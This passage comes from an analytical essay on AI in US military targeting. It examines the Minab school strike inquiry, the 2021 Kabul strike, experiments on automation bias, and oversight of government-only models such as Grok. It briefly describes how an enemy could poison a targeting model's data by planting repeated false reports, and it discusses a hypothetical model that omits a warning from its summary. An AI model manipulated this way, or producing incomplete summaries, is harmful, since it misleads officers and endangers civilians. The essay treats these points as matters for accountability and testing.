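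The most detailed explanation comes from the Los Angeles Times, as relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

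The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up, so the imagery's age cannot be the whole explanation. Someone who looked closely at it should have seen that the building no longer belonged to the base, though perhaps not that it was a school.

Vetting, the optional review by the intelligence agencies, could have caught the error, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism.

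The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes one of CNN's sources as saying officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because "it was obviously old info". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence is itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument about law and responsibility holds whether or not any software was involved.

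### What the sources say about AI

People suspected that AI had played a part before there was much evidence of any kind. The strike came days after the public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Lawfare notes that this timing prompted speculation that Claude was partly to blame. Defense One (2026) traces one early claim to a local news site that had quoted a Defense Department logistics programmer on the department's growing use of "a Claude-based system". The programmer may well have known that use of the system was growing, but the quoted remark does not mention Minab, and nothing suggests that the programmer saw the target folder.

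Other accounts present the campaign and the school together. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System (MSS) had helped identify top-priority targets, and the article includes a photograph of the ruined school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account gives evidence that the software suggested the school as a target. Even if the figure is right, the building could have been on a list that people had drawn up years before.

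In March, officials familiar with the inquiry told the New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common human error rather than a failure of AI. The following week, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources and called the early speculation about AI wrong. Those officials spoke weeks before the investigating general submitted his findings, so they can't have known what he would conclude.

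The October leak, by contrast, contains the only reported finding that connects AI to Minab. According to Crust News's summary of Bloomberg's report on the leaked document, the unpublished inquiry found that the strike rested on flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and "an overreliance on AI". This account is third-hand, and Crust News is openly hostile to the administration. Bloomberg is a careful organisation and the phrase may well be accurate, but it is extremely vague. The staff might have accepted a ranked list without opening the folders, or assumed that the software had already compared the databases. The general might also have been criticising the command's habits in general, without finding that AI had affected this target.

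The March and October accounts don't necessarily conflict. Relying too much on software is a human error, and a source who wanted to protect Maven could describe it that way. A finding against AI would embarrass a department that is extending Maven to every command, which is a reason to believe the finding. But it could also help the officers who approved the target by shifting some of the blame to the software.

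In their letter of 12 March, which Air Force Times quotes, House Democrats asked directly whether anyone had used AI, including MSS, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered in public, although a yes or no would have revealed little to Iran. In June senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account within a week. They received neither the account nor a date for it.

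Lawfare's article argues that the problem lies with the Defense Department and that it hardly matters whether AI was part of the process. This is persuasive as a judgement about blame, because the department chose its tools and checks, but it is less helpful for preventing another such strike, because the remedy depends on what went wrong. Engineers would need to connect the tools if an analyst's note sat in one that was unconnected, but a better database would not help if officers trusted a ranking they should have questioned.

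### The Kabul strike of August 2021

An earlier mistaken US strike, which no one suspected of involving AI, gives some idea of what the Pentagon may eventually release. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota that analysts had followed for about eight hours. Central Command said that the strike had removed an imminent threat to the airport from the local branch of Islamic State, and that large secondary explosions showed the car had held explosives. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike".

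The New York Times contradicted this account on 10 September. Its reporters identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and obtained security camera footage of him loading water containers at his office. Experts who studied the courtyard found no sign of a second large explosion. A week later Central Command admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and called it a "tragic mistake".

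The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike and reported in November that it had not violated the law. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. He also disclosed that the drone video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile was fired. His full report stayed classified, and in December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

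More detail emerged only because the New York Times sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The newspaper obtained the drone footage in January 2022 and, a year later, 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation. Those pages showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, while the command was still defending it in public.

The Pentagon voluntarily disclosed a conclusion, a death toll and a general description of the error, but withheld the material that showed what people had known at each moment. The finding of "confirmation bias" was useful, but readers could not have checked it without the video and the analysts' reports, and a finding of "overreliance on AI" would be at least as hard to check.

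The US took 19 days to make its admission about the Kabul strike. When the UN mission reported in September, more than six months after the Minab strike, the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility. Reporters in Kabul could visit the courtyard and interview the driver's colleagues, while those working on Minab have had to rely much more on satellite images and videos. The AP found that Iran's politicisation of the attack made independent reporting harder. The Pentagon therefore faces less pressure from contrary facts over Minab, although the evidence that the US fired the missile is already strong.

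### What it would take to blame a model

To attribute a mistaken strike to an AI model, investigators must show that someone used the model on that target and establish what information it received and what it produced. They must also show that a person who could affect the strike relied on the output, and that the outcome would have been different without the model.

A story can be plausible at every step and still be doubtful as a whole. If it makes five claims, and each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

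| Claim to prove | Records that would prove it | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used a model on this target | Maven's activity log for the target folder | US forces used Maven in the campaign. The leaked phrase about AI hints at a link to the school but names no system |
| What the model received | Prompts, source documents, database entries | Reporters have described the outdated entry. Nothing shows that a model processed it |
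| What the model returned | Saved summaries, labels or rankings | Nothing |
| Who relied on it | Approval records, interviews with staff | "Overreliance" implies that somebody did. No account identifies a person or a step |
| Without it, the strike would not have happened | Date of nomination, vetting records, a repeat run of the model | Nothing direct. The database error is older than the war |

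The public record of Minab so far does not fully establish any of the five, though it comes closest to establishing the first. If a language model was involved on 28 February, it was almost certainly Claude. But Maven also contains maps, databases and image-recognition models, and an officer could have looked up the school's coordinates in it without using any model.

The second claim has received too little attention. If the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note was one of Maven's many data sources, then either the software could have found the warning but did not show it to anyone, or it showed the warning and people ignored it. If the tool was not connected, no model in Maven could have had access to the note, and a summary that called the building part of a naval base would have accurately reflected its sources. In the hypothetical strike on the cold store, by contrast, the model left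 out an informant's report that it had been given. Criticizing a model for such an omission is usually better justified than criticizing it for repeating a bad database entry.

The final claim is the hardest to prove, and the leaks are mostly evidence that the mistake did not originate with AI. The entry had been wrong for years, so a staff working from printouts could have struck the same building. AI might still have made the strike more likely by speeding up the work until nobody had time to vet each target. Suppose, for illustration, that a staff using older methods would miss such an error 70% of the time, and a staff using faster software would miss it 90% of the time. Of every 90 errors missed with the software, 70 would have been missed anyway, so the chance that the software made the difference in any one of them is 20 in 90, or about 22%.

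That calculation leaves out errors that the software might catch and the older methods would have missed. Some targeting specialists told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to review. Such a check ought to find a school with a website and painted grounds, so it is reasonable to ask why the US military, which was already using Maven, apparently had no such check in place on 28 February.

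An inquiry with full access could test the model's part in this. Investigators could give the same version of the model the same documents several times, because its answers vary, and see whether it describes the building as a military site. They could then add the 2019 note and see whether the description changes. They could not repeat the officers' review under the same conditions, because the officers now know that the building was a school. The most useful evidence about the officers' part would be the date someone first nominated the building and the time each reviewer spent on its folder before the missile was launched.

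## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Officials in the United States and Israel respond to worries about AI in targeting by pointing out that a person approves each strike. How much protection that person offers depends on how people treat a machine's advice, and researchers can test this by looking for two opposite errors. Automation bias means relying on software more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgement. The "overreliance on AI" reported from the Minab inquiry would be automation bias.

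### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants practised on five clear pictures, then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. After most answers, a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

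They did so 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, people who knew least about the technology changed their answers in an estimated 20% of cases, people with moderate knowledge in 25%, and those who knew most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern fits that conclusion, although the differences are modest and changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes prompted by AI corrected an error for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew a lot.

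The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so trained people might behave differently.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The study's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct.

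Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), as a sensible user would. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the results, but they did not assign the training at random, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The study's other main finding, that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion, looks doubtful. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. But the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so these figures would mean people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes participants who kept a first answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping one's first answer does not necessarily reflect distrust.

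### Advice that nobody can check

Participants deferred much more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot gave a random opinion, and the participants decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

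The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after it.

The cadets had a guide to check the advice against, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image they had seen for 0.65 seconds. This probably explains much of the difference between the results. In the invented strike on the cold store, an officer who can open all forty reports is closer to the cadets' position, while one who has only the half-page summary is closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

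The experiment that most resembles real targeting found the opposite of automation bias. For "Black Box Warfare", researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but gives no figure for the aversion. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced it.

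A reader of the site reasonably asked whether people behave differently when researchers are watching, since the study mentions reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Officers in an experiment also don't have a commander waiting for more targets.

Reducing aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measured accuracy in two civilian tasks, predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Participants received predictions from an AI model, and some also received a language model's analysis. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong predictions. Adding a paragraph of reasoning to a recommended target may therefore make an officer more comfortable without improving the decision.

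### When the software plans better than people

Distrust would lead to worse decisions if the software were much better than the people using it. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment of September 2025. American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools from seven teams worked on problems such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools could produce courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

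The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the human planners under stress. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real data, and the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data for its software. Ohlund said none of the industry tools was ready for operational use.

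The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. More importantly, it compares people with machines, whereas the question for targeting is whether people decide better with a machine's advice than without it. The result is good evidence that some AI advice is worth having, but it doesn't show that officers can tell which advice.

People may also lack the time to check the advice. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes an earlier round in which two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of people. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to read 6,000 solutions. Software would have to filter them first, and that filtering would determine much of the choice.

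### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known field evidence on workload compares about 20 soldiers using the Maven Smart System (MSS) with the 2,000 staff behind a 2003 targeting cell in the Iraq war. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop MSS. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a development exercise in June 2023. Probasco wrote that the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", but they may not all have worked in it.

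Records from 2003 suggest that the two numbers are counts of different things. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account by Orban written during the war, describes the cell that handled urgent targets as a "25-person team". The cell was part of an air operations centre that had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The figure of 2,000 probably comes from that total.

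The centre's staff also planned air operations totalling more than 41,000 flights in a month, managed the airspace, coordinated rescues and arranged leaflet drops. The urgent targets and similar mobile ones accounted for 842 missions in those 30 days, or about 28 a day. If the corps's 20 people did only the work of the 25-person cell, the saving in staff was small. It could have been very large if they also did the work the rest of the centre did to support the cell, but nobody has published a breakdown of tasks that would show whether they did. According to *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), the cell also estimated the risk to civilians before each strike, so a fair comparison would have to include that work.

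The claim has grown as others have repeated it. A later CSET paper treats all 2,000 people as a single team whose work the corps's 20 could do. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that MSS cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, although Probasco compared staff numbers. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, gives a lower figure. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Economist, he said that planners using the system needed only a tenth as many people for a campaign as large as the Iraq war. Because he has an interest in Maven's success, his lower figure is more believable than a factor of 100, but it is still his own estimate.

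None of these figures measures accuracy. Maven saves work by bringing satellite images and approvals into one program, but a small staff can be fast because the software is good or because they check less. Army leaders described a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If all 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

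Probasco reports that soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. Experienced users evidently do not accept everything the software produces, which is reassuring, but they can react only to errors they notice.

### From the laboratory to a campaign

None of these experiments tests the situation in the cold store, where a language model summarises forty reports and an officer relies on the result. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research in those two fields, found no paper that measured whether AI support made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) recruited 32 working intelligence analysts, but it tested whether training improved a different skill, recognising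 fake pictures.

The cadet experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no warning. Leaving out the fish traders would cause this kind of error. An officer can check a wrong label against a picture but would have no hint that a sentence was missing.

The low stakes are another weakness. The cadets were volunteers who earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course, and their choices could not kill anyone. Fear of killing civilians might make real officers more careful than the cadets, while exhaustion and a long queue might make them less careful. I would not assume that these effects cancel out.

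The accuracy of the advice probably matters more than either. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and Holbrook's robot gave random advice. A system that an army keeps using is presumably right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one closely. Laboratory experiments could therefore underestimate over-trust in a mature system, even if such a system causes fewer mistakes overall.

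For the same reason, nobody can apply the cadets' 8.3% to the 2,000 targets in Cameron Stanley's declaration. That rate applies only to wrong recommendations, and no official has disclosed how many recommendations Maven made in that campaign or how many were wrong. Officers also work under orders, and if a unit's procedures require them to accept any target above a certain score, a test of individual bias would not detect the problem.

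The experiments do establish that human approval is a much better safeguard in some settings than in others. People resisted most bad advice in one setting and accepted most of it in another, and the bare statement that a human approved a strike is compatible with either result.

### What would make an approval informative

To judge an approval, an investigator needs to know how long the reviewer spent on each target, how often the reviewer rejected one, and what the reviewer could see. Two hypothetical units, North and South, both require an officer to approve every target before a strike. On the same night, the same software gives each unit's officer the same 60 nominations, including the cold store.

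| Invented log | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per target | 11 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Rejected or sent back | 9 of 60 (15%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| What the officer could open | The summary, its source reports and the no-strike list | The summary and a priority score |
| The cold store | Opened at 02:03; informant's report opened at 02:09; sent back at 02:14 with a question about the traders | Opened at 02:13:35; approved at 02:14:00 |

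Both units could truthfully say that a human had approved every target they struck, though North's officer spent 11 hours on the list and South's spent 25 minutes.

Each measure can mislead by itself. Twenty-five seconds may be enough for a final signature if two analysts have already spent the afternoon on the folder, and 11 minutes may include a phone call about something else. The log would therefore also have to cover the earlier reviewers and record which documents each of them opened. For the cold store, what the officer could see matters most, because South's officer could have studied the summary for an hour without learning about the traders.

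Rejection rates are easier to interpret when someone knows how many nominations were bad. Suppose a later audit finds that three of the 60 were. South's officer rejected only one, so at least two bad targets got through. North's officer rejected nine, at least six of which were sound, and delaying those could have led to deaths elsewhere. The rate still doesn't prove that North's officer caught all three bad nominations. A commander could test how well officers catch errors by putting known errors into a training queue and counting how many they find. This would in effect repeat the cadet experiment with the unit's own staff and software.

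Such records would also help with the dispute over Lavender. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect", and attribute Israel's use of the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Both accounts could be partly right, because a commander who accepts low confidence may also accept a short review. The Israeli military could resolve much of the disagreement by releasing the distribution of review times and a description of what was on the screen.

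## Oversight of AI models built only for governments

A military that uses a government-only model keeps the logs, decides who may read them and investigates its own mistakes. Armed forces have long handled weapons and intelligence in much the same way. This is riskier with language models, because much of what is known about their faults comes from outsiders who use them, and outsiders cannot use a government-only model.

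### Faults that outsiders would miss

Grok shows how much oversight depends on those outsiders. On 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the reported decision to give xAI access to classified systems. She listed cases in which the public version of Grok had given advice on committing murder, produced antisemitic text and generated sexualised images of children. Hundreds of thousands of private conversations with Grok had also appeared in Google search results. Users, reporters and researchers could document these problems because anyone can use the public version. If the government version left the fish traders out of its summary of the invented cold store, only people with security clearances could notice, and they could not lawfully publish the example.

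Suppliers often publish a safety report with a major commercial model but seldom publish one for the government version. The commercial report is a poor substitute, particularly where it measures how often the model refuses dangerous requests, because the government version may refuse less often. Evidence in Anthropic's lawsuits showed that the Pentagon tests models before deploying them, but the public doesn't see the test scenarios, the scores or the pass mark.

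Warren also relayed Wall Street Journal reports about government reviews of Grok. The National Security Agency had reportedly found security concerns that other models didn't share. People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting said it was more susceptible to data poisoning, in which manipulated or inaccurate material corrupts the data behind a system. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI reportedly circulated memos about Grok's safety and left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. These allegations are serious, and a senator's letter lends them authority, but they all come from one newspaper and the letter cites no second source for them.

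Data poisoning matters for targeting because an enemy can write some of what the model reads. If an enemy officer knew that the model gave too much weight to repeated claims, he could plant the same false report about the cold store in five places.

Warren asked for the agreement with xAI and for details of any tests of Grok. She also asked whether the Pentagon planned to put it in critical operational systems, and what would keep it from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions". She wanted answers by 30 March, and it is unclear whether Hegseth replied. The day after her letter, a press report quoted the Pentagon as saying that Grok was not yet in classified use. Cameron Stanley's declaration in June, filed in a lawsuit over gas turbines, said it was in the Maven Smart System (MSS). That answered her question about operational systems, but the published parts of the declaration do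 not answer her questions about testing and safeguards, and a single senator cannot compel the Pentagon to answer them.

xAI also discloses unusually little about the commercial version of Grok. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, scored companies on 100 disclosures about their main models, and xAI's total of 14 tied for last place. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which explains the score item by item, gives the company zero on 25 of the first 26 indicators. These cover training data, computing power and energy. xAI earned its only point in that group because it had disclosed that it trains Grok on its own computers.

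The index measures public disclosure, not safety, and it doesn't cover the Grok Gov Model. xAI may have given the Pentagon everything it didn't publish. But outsiders would normally try to infer the behaviour of a closed government version from the commercial version's documentation, and xAI has published little of that.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". With a supervised weapon, an operator can monitor the attack and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets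 that an operator has selected.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* largely doesn't apply to MSS, because people choose the targets. Treating MSS and the aircraft it directs as a single weapon system, as a critic might, would change little. The directive classes a weapon that cues or prioritises targets for an operator as semi-autonomous, and purely semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review that most new autonomous ones must pass. If Grok ranked the cold store first and an officer approved it, the directive would not require that review for Grok.

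The directive is also less strict than officials suggest. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive allows weapons that attack without further human intervention if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Outsiders cannot work out its meaning from past cases either. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

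### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, and there is no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up AI adoption. It rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it, which had required agencies to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

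One little-noticed order in NSPM-11 could matter more for targeting than the update to the directive. It required a governance policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, by 3 September. The officials writing the policy were supposed to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. MSS is almost certainly a national security system, so if the officials copied the civilian rules on testing and inventories, the policy would cover decision support regardless of how the Pentagon defined a weapon. A separate order required standard methods for testing AI by 3 October and allows officials to publish them "where appropriate". If they did, outsiders could judge whether a test was any good without seeing its results.

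NSPM-11 does not require anyone to record what a model contributed to a strike. Its accountability section covers censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders responsible for preventing them. The president also ordered a classified annex, so the public text may not be the complete policy.

### Who can inspect a model

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions. The office is well suited to testing MSS, but the Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. By contrast, when the Department of War announced Grok for Government, it named Stanley's office as one of two responsible for expanding the use of frontier models. The announcement cites a data-security accreditation but no test of accuracy.

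The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests advanced models, mainly for dangerous capabilities such as assistance with cyberattacks. It relies on voluntary agreements with companies and has no authority over the Pentagon's use of a model. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up another voluntary framework to assess the cyber capabilities of frontier models. A model that passes these tests could still leave an informant's report out of a summary.

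Inspectors general can examine how AI models are actually used. The Pentagon's inspector general audits the department from within and has legal authority to demand the logs behind a strike, including classified ones. However, federal law lets the defense secretary block an inquiry that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if the secretary considers blocking it necessary for national security, and the inspector general must then inform Congress. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and withhold money, but the majority party usually controls both powers, and a committee must know that a record exists before it can request it.

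Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason given in the preamble is that national security remains each member state's responsibility. A version of Grok that a European army bought only for targeting would therefore fall outside the Act, even though the Act covers the public version when xAI offers it in Europe. If the army later lent its version to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use.

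### Bills before Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on military AI to its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require systems to let operators intervene and to keep records of "target selection data and logic". It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text largely follows a Democratic bill, but the Republican majority accepted it, so record-keeping evidently has some support in both parties. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes another Democratic contribution, intended to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

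A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4682, would require records of "human operator actions sufficient to enable post-engagement review". For the cold store, those records could show which pages the approving officer opened. But neighbouring clauses refer to the status of a "weapon system", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the requirement does not cover MSS.

House members addressed decision support more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". In a subcommittee draft, the committee put a section on updating the policy right after one on deploying AI models rapidly, and the two aims could easily conflict.

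CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring MSS under existing policy fairly quickly. But MSS also supports recruitment, and a recruiter's search tool does not need a weapons review. A better rule would depend on what the software does with a target.

These provisions are not yet law. The House passed its bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appeared the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not settled everything. The summer drafts are therefore good evidence of what each committee wanted, but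 not of what the Pentagon will have to do.

Congress has already legislated on narrower points. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives its review of autonomous weapons. The legal research group LawAI lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the act's notable provisions. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticises the annual defence bill for failing to address the spread of subscription software, such as Maven, in surveillance and targeting.

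A general law on frontier AI would help only if it covered models that a company supplies exclusively to a government. If the law's duties began when a company released a model to the public, they might not apply to the Grok Gov Model.

### Five proposals and their costs

The most basic proposal is to log the model version, the prompt and the output for every target. Without such a log, an investigator cannot tell whether the model received the informant's report and left it out of its output, or never received it. Storage would be cheap. A token takes up about four bytes of text, so the 20 billion tokens that MSS processed in a day at one point in the Iran campaign would come to about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Security would cost far more, because an enemy who obtained the archive would learn what American intelligence knew. Staff would also have to link each output to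 the right target folder, including outputs that an analyst had copied into another document. Commanders are likely to oppose the logs, since they may fear that lawyers will use them against them. Officers may also stop asking the model awkward questions if they expect an investigator to read them.

Logs show what happened, but people should be able to learn that a model omits warnings without waiting for a bad strike. Independent evaluators with security clearances could test the government version itself. They might have it summarize 300 invented folders, each containing one fact that ought to stop a strike. If all 300 summaries included the fact, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the model would omit such a fact from fewer than 1% of its summaries of similar folders. The result might not hold for real folders, which may be messier.

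The main drawback of independent evaluation is delay. Suppliers update their models often, and each update could change the result. Few people have both a security clearance and the necessary technical skill. NSPM-11 requires officials to adopt the newest models quickly, so they will probably oppose any test that takes months, and suppliers may not want outsiders to study their models' weaknesses. A short test for each update and a full one twice a year would be a reasonable compromise.

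With regular reports to Congress, lawmakers would no longer have to depend on letters like Warren's. In another example, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in June about the revision of Directive 3000.09 and had not heard back when NOTUS published its article. The direct burden of reporting would be modest, mostly staff time and some risk of leaks. Presidents of both parties have resisted sharing operational details, and this administration complains in NSPM-11 of "undue bureaucracy". What the Pentagon has to report matters more than how often. If the requirement covered only autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could truthfully report that it had used none in a campaign in which MSS had ranked thousands of buildings.

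Audits after civilian harm would address a failing that Airwars identified: the military's assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, likewise concluded in July that the measures before Congress left important gaps in civilian protection. After a credible report of deaths, an auditor would secure the logs and run the same version of the model on the same documents. The Pentagon would therefore have to keep old versions and the tools connected to them in working order for years.

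Commanders can reasonably object to such audits, because an auditor who knows that the building was a school may find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. Audits of known harm also cannot show how often the software fails, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Auditors would also need to review a random sample of strikes that drew no complaint.

The last proposal is for public summaries in a fixed vocabulary. Officials would have to write "summarised", "ranked" or "aimed" where they now write "enabled" or "supported". Such summaries would take little effort to write, but Pentagon lawyers would probably oppose them because each one could count as official acknowledgement. Some suppliers may also prefer the vague verbs, which let a company take credit for a whole campaign.

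### The case for leaving it to the military

The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep test results from the public. If evaluators found that a model tended to ignore the last pages of a long report, an enemy who read their findings could bury or plant information accordingly. But cleared inspectors and the relevant committees already handle secrets at least as sensitive, so secrecy does not justify keeping the results from them.

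Critics of regulation also worry about speed. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that lawmakers can write a policy and find it outdated six months later, and that they have to consider what adversaries are doing. Detailed technical rules probably would become outdated quickly, but a duty to log prompts and outputs would stay useful much longer because it doesn't depend on how the model works. Of the proposals, only evaluation before deployment would necessarily slow anything down, since logging can be automatic and reports and audits come after the strike.

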